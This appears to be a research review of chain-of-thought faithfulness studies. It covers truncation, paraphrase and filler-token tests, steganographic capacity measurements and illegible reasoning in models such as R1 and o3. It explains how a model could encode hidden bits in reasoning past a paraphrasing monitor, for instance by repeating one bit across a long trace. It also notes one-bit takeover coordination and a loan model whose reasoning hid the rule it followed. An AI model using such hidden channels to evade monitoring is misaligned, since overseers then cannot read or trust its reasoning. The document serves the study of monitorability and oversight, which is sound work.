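Lanham and colleagues summarised the truncation results by plotting how often the answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning they had kept, then measuring the area above the curve. The area is zero if the answer never changes, and a larger area means the answer depends more on the reasoning. They did the same for the tests with added mistakes, using the share of the reasoning that came before the mistake.

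| Task | Area, cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
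| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three school science sets. LogiQA's answers depended on the reasoning more than those of any other task except AQuA, yet the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. Presumably it turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, and such cancelling makes average scores misleading.

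Adding mistakes produces larger areas than truncation on every task. This may be because a false sentence pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a missing one only withholds help. But after inserting a mistake, Lanham and colleagues also had the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning, which sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake. The gap between the two columns therefore can't be attributed to the mistakes alone.

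The areas are low on easy tasks partly because the model gets most questions right with or without reasoning. On ARC Easy, its accuracy was 96% in both cases. Each set of answers was wrong on 4% of the questions, so the two sets could differ on at most 8%, however closely the model followed its reasoning. The accuracies on AQuA, 28% and 43%, impose no such limit.

The same arithmetic complicates the study's best-known result, on model size. Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, recording only how often the answer with reasoning matched the answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the largest model's. On six, it changed that model's answer more often than any other size's, since models below 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning. In a further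 experiment with addition problems of two to sixteen numbers, larger models again changed their answers less often, as did models of a given size on easier sums.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of openly available models. One of them, Pythia, showed a similar pattern, though the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. They also found that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, with or without reasoning, which makes them seem to ignore what they wrote. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, counted how often the model still picked the same letter, and divided the original measure by that rate.

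The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the small models. Accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the corrected measure (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a measure is very informative about faithfulness, and they seem to be right. A large model that can answer a school science question outright doesn't need written reasoning for it, but the result does not show how the model uses reasoning on problems it can't solve without writing.

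### What the paraphrase and filler tests found

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the model's written reasoning and found that accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks, regardless of how much they reworded. They concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the accuracy gains from the reasoning.

They also checked how often the model reached the same answer as before. Agreement mostly rose smoothly as more sentences were reworded, as one would expect if the reworded text still passed on its contents and left the model less to write anew. If early sentences had stored intermediate results in their wording, rewording them would have erased those results and forced the model to redo the work, so agreement would have stayed flat or fallen. The curves for AQuA and LogiQA were somewhat flatter at the start in chains of six sentences.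 This exception counts slightly against the first interpretation because these two tasks depend most on the reasoning, but accuracy did not fall there either.

This test could detect only a dependency no larger than the accuracy gain from reasoning. On ARC Easy, reasoning raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so even if a code in the wording had supplied the entire gain, removing it would have lowered accuracy by less than a point. Reasoning added fifteen points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than five on every other task, so most of the accuracy evidence against such a code comes from AQuA.

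The test could also miss a hidden code. The model wrote the remaining sentences itself after the reworded beginning, so it could have put a code back into them or recomputed whatever the rewrite had destroyed. A null result is therefore evidence against a code that sits in the early sentences and is hard to rebuild, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds. Still, no one had trained this model to hide anything, and an elaborate code in four sentences about school science would have been surprising.

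The filler test also came out negative. Periods did not increase accuracy at any length, and accuracy dropped slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long runs of periods were unlike anything in the model's training. Wei, Wang and colleagues had already tried a version of this test on maths word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They had models write one dot for each character in the equation needed for the solution, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues extended the test to more tasks and many lengths.

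*LLMs Are (Mostly) Not Helped by Filler Tokens* (Sachan, 2023) explains why filler should help less than real reasoning. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only up the stack and forward to later tokens. Filler tokens add positions that can compute in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest possible sequence of steps. When a model writes real reasoning, each token it chooses is fed back into the first layer, so a result from the top layer can start another pass through the stack. Filler tokens can't carry results back this way because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

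Sachan found no benefit from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. The null result was therefore already in doubt in 2023, and *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that several later models gain from filler. A negative filler test also applies only to computation over periods. A model might do similar computation at the positions of meaningful words, and replacing those words with periods would remove their meaning too.

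Lanham and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that reasoning might help through its style, by prompting the model to imitate a more careful writer regardless of the steps' content. They cite evidence against this from Wei and colleagues. They also concede that without independent knowledge of how the model reaches its answers, they can't tell whether their list of hypotheses is complete or how much weight each test deserves.

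### Measuring what survives a rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started from the negative paraphrase result. If the models of the time did not hide reasoning in their wording, nobody could study the problem by observing them, so Roger and Greenblatt deliberately built hidden codes. They mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date.

Roger and Greenblatt began by showing that a model can learn to use such a code. The model had to give the political opinion a user would like to hear. The user's biography gave only their birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out which of 18 elections this was and who had won. One version of GPT-3.5, trained to answer directly, matched the user's politics 54% of the time. Another was trained to open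 its answer with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each standing for one election. It matched the user's politics 80% of the time, although nothing in its text looked like reasoning about the user.

The version with the code also had more tokens before its answer, so the gain might have come from the extra computation. As a control, the researchers trained a model to open with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly, so the gain came from the match between sentence and election. This is an early planted dependency, but it was not entirely reliable, because the model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs.

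To find out how well a rewrite removes codes in general, Roger and Greenblatt used the following procedure:

1. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A weaker model paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the string from the paraphrase.
4. A judge compares the quality of the answer before and after the paraphrase.

The judge is needed because a rewrite that ruins the answer would be a poor defence, and training would eliminate a code that ruins it. The paraphraser has to be weak because a stronger one might decode the message and reproduce it in the rewrite.

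Roger and Greenblatt tried several kinds of code. Some slightly shifted the probabilities of words throughout the text, a technique borrowed from watermarking, which marks text so that software can recognise it as machine-written. Others put the message into the choice of opening or into an irrelevant detail, and in one the model devised its own method. Most were stronger than anything a model of the time could have carried out by itself, because the encoder and decoder could agree on secrets in advance, run ordinary programs and make extra calls to a language model. Roger and Greenblatt used such strong codes because they wanted an estimate that erred on the high side.

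The amount that gets through is the capacity, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. Suppose that each message has n bits and that the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction f of cases. If every other case yields a random wrong message, the capacity per answer is

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1−f) log₂(1−f) is the uncertainty about whether the message arrived intact. Together, the two subtracted terms measure the uncertainty about the original message that remains after seeing the decoder's output. C is therefore n bits when the decoder is always right and zero when it does no better than guessing. For long messages, C is roughly f times n. The formula tends to underestimate capacity because it counts a message with a single wrong bit as completely lost, but two other ways of estimating capacity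 did not change the overall results.

Because C is an average, it can hide rare successes. For example, if a 30-bit message arrives intact in 6% of answers and scrambled in the rest, C is only about 1.5 bits per answer.

A scheme can occasionally get a long message past a paraphraser by putting it in plain view, for example as an invented name, and relying on the paraphraser to overlook it. Roger and Greenblatt show that if the decoder and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other, the capacity is about n·q·(1 − q). For a 30-bit message and a 90% chance of spotting it, that is 2.7 bits per answer. A judge that penalised suspicious-looking answers ruled out the most blatant of these schemes, but a version that checked its answers first and replaced suspicious ones with harmless ones still got about 2 bits through.

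Paraphrasing almost always brought the capacity below 2 bits per answer. In their post on the study, *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt put the typical answer at about 750 bytes, or roughly 750 characters. Two bits in 750 bytes is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which they round to 3.

This figure holds only if the paraphraser is given the question and instructed to keep only what is relevant to it, and if abnormal answers are penalised. A paraphraser given only the text removed much less, especially when the message was in an irrelevant detail, because it could not identify the detail as irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues had a good reason to withhold the question from their paraphraser, but doing so probably also made it worse at removing a code.

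Paraphrasing cost little quality on algebra problems and about 8% on a set of more varied instructions.

### Sixty bits in a long chain of reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt report that the answers that Llama 2, an open-weights model, gave to algebra questions contain about 521 bits of entropy in 807 bytes, or nearly 650 bits per kilobyte. Entropy here measures how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. A rewrite that leaves 3 bits per kilobyte therefore removes more than 99% of the text's capacity to hold hidden information.

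Reasoning texts have grown much longer since 2023, however. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a chain-of-thought of 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 English words, could carry

20 × 3 = 60 bits

This is enough for seven characters of plain text, or for 14 intermediate results like those in the election experiment, where picking one of 18 elections takes about 4.2 bits.

Sixty bits is enough for some uses and too little for others. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that such a limit makes encoded reasoning mostly useless, which is plausible for long hidden calculations, since sixty bits won't hold the working of a difficult proof. But a decision to approve or refuse a loan takes only one bit, as does the message that a piece of code should pass review. Roger and Greenblatt grant that a single bit might be enough for AI systems to coordinate a sudden takeover, and that limiting capacity is not a sufficient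 defence in that case.

A single bit can also get through reliably, because a model can repeat it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each kilobyte of a 20-kilobyte text hides one copy of a yes-or-no answer, and that each copy is right only 75% of the time after the rewrite. Each copy then conveys 0.19 bits, far below the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured. If the errors are independent, though, the majority of the 20 copies is right about 99% of the time. Together, the copies use less than 4 of the 60 bits that the measured rate would allow.

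A low capacity per kilobyte therefore offers little reassurance about yes-or-no decisions. It is more useful to estimate how many bits the harmful behaviour needs, which Roger and Greenblatt suggest doing by training models to carry out a dangerous task with as little communication as possible. They also suggest limiting how much text a model can read at once.

A model reads its own words as it writes them, so a paraphrase made after the reasoning is finished cannot stop the model from using a code along the way. Roger and Greenblatt propose cutting long reasoning into pieces and paraphrasing each piece before the model continues. They expect this to work badly for short reasoning, because it is difficult to paraphrase a few words at a time.

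Their figure also depends on the models they used. They list reasons it might be too high, such as the outside programs and shared secrets, and reasons it might be too low. A model trained for a long time might find codes that no researcher would think of. And as writers become more capable, a paraphraser weak enough to trust may no longer be able to follow the text it is rewriting. In a computer program, it may be unable to tell whether two steps can safely be swapped, so it has to leave their order alone. It may also be unable to replace a well-chosen example with another, and a free choice among eight equally good examples carries 3 bits. I would not expect the 2023 figure to hold for the models of 2026.

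### What both studies assume about paraphrase

Lanham and colleagues treat unchanged accuracy after a paraphrase as evidence that the original wording carried nothing important. Roger and Greenblatt use paraphrasing to remove hidden codes from an answer while keeping it useful. Both approaches assume that a paraphrase keeps a text's meaning and removes everything else.

Their own examples cast doubt on the first part of this. One chain-of-thought in the study by Lanham and colleagues ends by saying that light and sound are similar only in that both are waves, so the answer is C. The paraphrase leaves out the choice of C and ends by saying that the two differ in many fundamental ways. In an example from Roger and Greenblatt, a model multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphraser, which could see the question, silently corrected the result to 1/208. A tester scoring the final answer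 would have counted this correction as an effect of rewording.

It is no safer to assume that paraphrasing removes everything else. Another of Roger and Greenblatt's examples is a list of ten benefits of exercise, and the paraphrase rewords every item but keeps their order. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so if any order would do, the order could encode nearly 22 bits, more than ten times the limit of 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt deliberately left out codes that exploit a particular habit of the paraphraser, because a defender could train the habit away once it was known. That is fair for a defence that people keep improving, but a tester who uses an off-the-shelf paraphraser gets its habits too. When Anwar and colleagues later tried two paraphrasing prompts on planted codes, the milder one left most of the codes readable and the harsher one damaged the meaning.

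## Filler tokens and illegible reasoning, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 filler test was negative for the models of its time, but the design of language models does not rule out a positive result. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute an internal state at each token. The state at a dot placed after a question can hold part of the solution, which the model can use when it produces the answer.

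Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since information moves only forward to later tokens. Filler adds only parallel computation, so it should help most with problems that split into independent parts.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a problem of this kind, called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them have digits in each place that add up to a number ending in 0. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

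A list of 12 strings contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. The model can use each dot to add up one pair and, in the next layer, check whether a third string completes a matching triple. At the answer position, it then only has to detect whether any dot found a match. No dot's computation depends on another dot's result.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On problems with 12 strings, the version with dots reached 100% accuracy, while the version without them reached 66%, which is close to guessing on their data. The version without dots was trained for five times as many passes through the data, so a lack of training doesn't explain the gap. With six strings, both versions could learn the task.

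In a second task, the model counted pairs that sum to zero. A code at the end of the list determined how to decipher the digits, so the model couldn't start counting before it reached the code. The filler was the list repeated with dots in between. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without, and 95.1% with written working. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

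Models needed specialized training to use the filler dots. Half of the 3SUM training examples wrote out all the pairwise sums, in a form that dots could compute in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They also tried training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as human reasoning usually does, and in eight of nine runs the model did not learn to use the dots. Ordinary text is full of such step-by-step reasoning, so it seemed unlikely to teach models to use filler, and they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from it.

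A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input is. Adding filler doesn't change this limit if the number of filler tokens grows at most polynomially with input length, but written reasoning can let the transformer solve problems outside the class. Within TC⁰, filler seems to help with nested conditions of the form "there is an a, and a b, and a c, such that ...". With n inputs and k nested conditions, nᵏ filler tokens are enough to give each combination its own token. The experiments support but do not prove the conjecture that transformers can't solve such problems without filler.

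### Larger models gain without the special training

Greenblatt, who had worked with Roger on hidden codes, returned to the question in late 2025. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he had 17 models answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. They answered either directly, after a count from 1 to a fixed number, or after several copies of the question. The table gives some of his results on generated arithmetic.

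| Model | Question once | Count to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with either method. Dots and "lorem ipsum" dummy text did about as well as counting. Greenblatt also tested whether the gain came merely from telling the model it had extra space. The model still scored 50.4% without that explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens".

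A single filler test can be badly misleading. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points, but repeating the question raised it by 15, so a tester who tried only counting might wrongly conclude that the model can't use extra tokens. On factual questions that chain three facts together, counting nearly doubled its score, from 18% to 34%. Numbers may be a bad filler for this model when the problem is also made of numbers. DeepSeek V3 gained nothing significant here, but filler almost doubled its accuracy on systems of equations in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues.

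Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models with and without a count to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is the least reliable. The model's interface doesn't let researchers write the beginning of its reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which answers were scored. The width of the error bar suggests that the 91.7% is based on only about a twelfth as many answers as the corresponding figure for Opus 4.5. If the missing answers were mostly to hard problems, the score would rise even if the filler had no effect.

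The effect of a given kind of filler also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no examples and raised it when there were ten. Neither fine-tuning on examples nor reinforcement learning gave the model an advantage from filler that lasted into testing.

It isn't clear how large a model has to be to benefit from filler tokens. Claude 3 Opus was the first model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain, and weaker models showed little or none. But *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains on multiple-choice questions even in small open models, which tended to benefit from almost any added token. The best type of token differed between models, and more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt performance in all but one. These gains may not be the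 same phenomenon Greenblatt measured, since they could come from a shift in how the model picks a letter.

### What the model stores at the dots

A higher score shows that the filler helped, but not how. Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside the model. They gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?", followed by ten dots, and translated the internal state at each dot into the token it most resembled. The first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

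A model may not use all the information that can be decoded from its states, so they also tested whether transplanting the states changed its answers. They ran the model on two questions that differed in one fact, and copied only the stored states at the dots from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer. Most transplants did not carry the whole answer across, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to have raised the rank of that particular number.

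In both runs, the text at the transplanted positions was the same row of dots, so rewording or decoding it could not have revealed the difference between the runs.

A model can improve its accuracy with filler tokens it writes itself. When the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 was given examples and asked not to reason in words, it wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

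### Training on the wrong reasoning

Besides filler, which has no content, researchers have tested text that looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained transformers on problems paired with corrupted or irrelevant reasoning traces (another name for chains of thought), and the models still solved new problems well. So a trace can improve a model's answers without correctly describing how to reach them.

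A model trained on sound reasoning traces may depend on their content. The experiment does not rule this out, because it did not alter the text in front of such a model. ROAR, which retrains an image classifier after deleting pixels, has the same limitation. A model trained only on irrelevant traces may learn to treat them as filler, or as a signal that an answer is due, so its results do not show that the meaning of reasoning never matters.

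In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open models write a reasoning trace for each of several thousand multiple-choice questions. The models had 4 to 120 billion parameters and already reasoned in ordinary language. The researchers then gave each model a changed version of its own trace, with exactly as many tokens as the original, and forced it to answer.

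| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

The ranges cover the five models on two sets of questions. A trace from another question helped slightly at best and lowered the score by 18 points at worst. For these models and questions, most of the benefit came from the trace's content about the specific question.

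The two results are compatible, because one concerns what a model can learn to do and the other concerns what existing models do with the text they write. How much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning may vary with the training method. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a study of the Qwen2.5 models, found that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy without reliably making the reasoning more important to the answer. A little training on example reasoning beforehand could fix this.

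### The case of R1's illegible reasoning

Models sometimes produce odd text without any researcher interfering. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that several models trained by reinforcement learning lapsed into near-gibberish. Jose gave one of them, DeepSeek's open-weights model R1, 100 science questions three times each and had GPT-4o rate how illegible the reasoning was. The average rating was 4.30, and 29.4% of the traces scored above 7.

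Much of that illegibility turned out to come from a fault in how R1 was being run. Because R1's weights are public, many companies run copies of it, and nearly all of Jose's R1 data came from one of them. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company's copy. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been most illegible.

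Jose accepted the criticism, saying that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. He added that the judge had sometimes marked reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes assessing reasoning by its effect on weaker models that have to work with it, which avoids relying on a judge's subjective judgment.

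Two of Jose's tests seemed to give conflicting results. In an ablation, models became less accurate when they had to answer from only the legible parts of a trace, as if they had been using the illegible parts. In a resampling test, he drew 100 fresh traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right.

Deleting illegible passages can lower a model's accuracy even when legibility does not predict accuracy across newly sampled traces. Suppose a question requires an intermediate value, which the model writes in a garbled passage in half of its new traces and in a clear sentence in the other half. If it answers correctly 70% of the time in both cases, legibility does not predict accuracy. Deleting the garbled passages removes the value from those traces, so their accuracy might drop to 30%. The ablation tests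 the effect of a passage in an existing trace, while resampling compares whole traces. In this example, the model needed the value but could have written it clearly.

The opposite pattern is just as possible. A model that is failing to solve a problem may write muddled text and then answer wrongly. Legible traces would then be followed by correct answers more often, even though deleting the muddled text would not correct any wrong ones.

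Both tests also have weaknesses. Deleting passages leaves gaps in the text, which may confuse the model for reasons unrelated to what the passages contained. It also removes any extra computation at those tokens. In the resampling test, Jose noted that accuracy rose or fell with legibility on many individual questions. Some of that is surely chance. If the 100 traces for a question split evenly into clear and unclear, and half the answers are right, the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Even with no real effect, about five questions in 100 would then show a difference of 20 points or more.

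### Why a model might write odd words

The faulty R1 copies don't explain every case of illegible reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning, where the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text (Schoen et al., 2025, quoted in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*).

One explanation is that models reason in a private code, but so far there is little direct evidence for it. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* rewarded a small model for both correct answers and illegible reasoning. After up to 4 million attempts at math problems, the model's performance was still far below that of very short legible reasoning. This suggests that an efficient code is hard to find, at least for a model of that size.

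The odd words could also serve as filler, giving the model positions at which to compute something, or they could do nothing. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that reinforcement learning is cruder than people imagine. When a trace ends in a reward, training makes everything in it more likely, including parts that had no influence on the answer. Those parts stay unless something penalises them.

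Biddulph's main evidence comes from a loan-approval model with 7 billion parameters. For *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues had trained it to follow simple hidden rules, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model followed its rule, but its reasoning rarely mentioned the rule and discussed other things instead. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the model answer without reasoning. Its agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning.

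Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar situation. That reading is generous, because if approvals and refusals were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The eight-point difference between the two prompts does suggest that unfamiliarity played some part. It would have been useful to also test filler of the same length as the reasoning, which would have preserved the extra tokens and kept the format closer to what the model was used to.

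Commenters pointed out to Biddulph, and he accepted, that leftover words should also be rarer where training penalises length, because the penalty would favour dropping useless words. He worries that it would also favour packing more meaning into fewer words.

Words may also drift, slowly changing in use because nothing in training holds them to ordinary English. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of these behaviours, lists drift separately from steganography. Anyone who learns the vocabulary can still read a drifted text. In the discussion of o3, one participant quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gives the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script as 0.55%, up from 0.016% in GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones.

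The explanations can hold for different parts of the same text. Schoen argues that o3's endless repetitions came almost entirely from safety training after the main reinforcement learning. Before the safety training, the model already used words strangely but repeated them less. His opponents agree that the repetitions probably did nothing, but they doubt that reinforcement learning normally produces strange wording, since they find other companies' models much easier to read. Neither side has much controlled evidence, and the companies disclose too little about their training to settle the question.

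### Keeping the length and changing the content

The best control for telling a message from extra computation is one Ballon and colleagues used on ordinary reasoning. They replaced the original text with irrelevant text of the same length and, in a separate test, scrambled the order of the original tokens. For a suspicious passage, the explanations predict roughly the following results.

| Change to the passage | It carries a message | It gives room to compute | It is a leftover |
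|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Accuracy falls | Little change | No change |
| Same tokens, scrambled | Falls if the order matters | Little change | No change |

Deletion can't tell the first two explanations apart, so Jose's ablation leaves open what the illegible passages were for. Replacing the passages with irrelevant text can, because it removes any message but keeps the token positions. Scrambling the tokens then gives some idea of whether a message depends on the choice of words or their order. If accuracy survives, the choice of words may be enough. The modest gain that Ballon and colleagues found with scrambled traces probably has an innocent explanation of this kind, since a trace about a chemistry question will contain the name of the right compound several times, whatever the token order.

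The predictions hold only if the model can compute equally well over the replacement and the original, and often it can't. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambling a count or an alphabet lowered scores by about 10 points compared with the same filler in order, although neither version contained a message. A tester who saw a similar drop after scrambling a suspicious passage could easily conclude that the scrambling had broken a code. Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point loss from counting would be even more misleading.

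It makes sense to try several replacements and judge by the one that reduces performance least, as Li and Janson did when they searched for the best constant. If dots, a count, dummy text and a repeated question all lower accuracy by about the same amount, the replaced passage probably had content that the model used. If one of them leaves accuracy intact, the model didn't need that content, even if the others lowered accuracy a lot.

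Even a clear fall in accuracy doesn't show that the content was hidden. Replacing a trace with irrelevant text, like truncating it, removes the plain meaning along with any code. Ballon and colleagues found large gains from intact traces, but one would expect the same if the reasoning meant only what it appears to mean. To isolate a code, a tester has to change the wording while keeping the meaning.

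## Rewriting reasoning and retraining on it, 2025 to 2026

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of a chain of thought, because a paraphrase of the whole would have revealed the answer. Two years later, Roger tested complete chains of thought by training a fresh copy of the model to reason like the paraphrases and then giving it new problems, instead of showing the paraphrases to the model that had written the originals.

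The concern was that training might have taught a model to use formatting as memory. It could store a yes as a numbered list or a no as a bulleted list, then read the value back several paragraphs later, while a person reading the text would see only ordinary reasoning about a maths problem.

### How the test works

1. Take a model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and collect traces that led to correct answers.
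2. Have another model paraphrase each trace.
3. Go back to the base model, the version from before that training, and teach one copy to imitate the original traces.
4. Teach a second copy to imitate the paraphrases.
5. Give both copies new problems, let them write their own reasoning, and compare their accuracy.

The paraphraser is not used in the last step. If the first copy scores much higher, the originals contained something useful that paraphrasing removed. That could be a code, but it could also be ordinary facts or a style that is easier for the base model to imitate.

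Retraining tests a model indirectly. A more direct test is to paraphrase the reasoning piece by piece as the model writes it, so that the model sees only a rewording of its earlier reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed this as a defence. One reader of Roger's results argued for this test because a model that still solved the problems would have to be relying on the meaning of the text.

Roger had tried it in an exploratory experiment, and it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to split its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Without that control, a tester could easily have concluded that paraphrasing had broken a hidden code.

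Roger also noted that mathematical reasoning has no obvious places to split for paraphrasing, since a line may hold only an equation, with nothing to reword. And once the model continues from a paraphrase, its next paragraph probably picks up some of the paraphraser's style before being paraphrased in turn. After many rounds, the reasoning could deteriorate even if it had no hidden dependencies. Roger suggested first training a model on traces split into tagged blocks, then paraphrasing its reasoning as it is generated. This would remove the effect of the tags, but the reworded text would still be unfamiliar to the model.

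Retraining avoids the problem because each copy learns the style in which it will later write. However, like the retrained image classifiers of Hooker and colleagues, the copies are not the original model. The test shows whether a model can learn to reason well without whatever the paraphrases removed. It does not show whether the original model uses a code, since a model may use one it does not need.

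### Results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger took 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's first reasoning models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He dropped about one trace in ten, along with its paraphrase, because the paraphrase was more than 25% shorter or longer than the original. He scored each copy on 1,500 samples from MATH.

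| Text used for training | Base model | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of whole traces | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Very close to the copy trained on originals |
| Paraphrases made in chunks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly lower |
| Originals or paraphrases | Four weaker models | Much lower overall, with little difference between the two |
| Traces with 5% of words removed | One of the weaker models | Slightly lower |
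| Traces with 20% of words removed | The same weaker model | Much lower |
| A count from 1 to 3,000 | The same weaker model | Poor, and no better than answering directly |

Training on empty reasoning also gave poor results. Roger put the difference between answering MATH problems with and without reasoning at more than 50 percentage points. This makes the setting far more sensitive than that of Lanham and colleagues, where reasoning added at most 15 points. A code that supplied a tenth of the benefit would add at least 5 points on MATH, compared with at most 1.5 on their tasks.

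The count from 1 to 3,000 tests whether the reasoning helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. It evidently did not for this model, but the result can't be generalized to several later models, because they do gain from filler.

Randomly removing one word in five should destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but it also destroys much of the meaning. Roger therefore removed words from both the originals and the paraphrases. If only the originals had contained a code, removal should have hurt the copy trained on them more, but he found no significant difference. He still called the evidence ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text while performing well. Removal would also have hurt both copies equally if the paraphrases had preserved the code.

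### What the paraphrases changed

Roger published several traces next to their paraphrases, which were far from faithful. In one trace, the model correctly calculated the cosecant of 330° as −2 and proposed to double-check, but the paraphrase has "This is wrong" before the check. The copy trained on such paraphrases also learned to call correct results wrong. On the same problem, it correctly calculated the coordinates of a point on the unit circle, then said they were wrong and started again.

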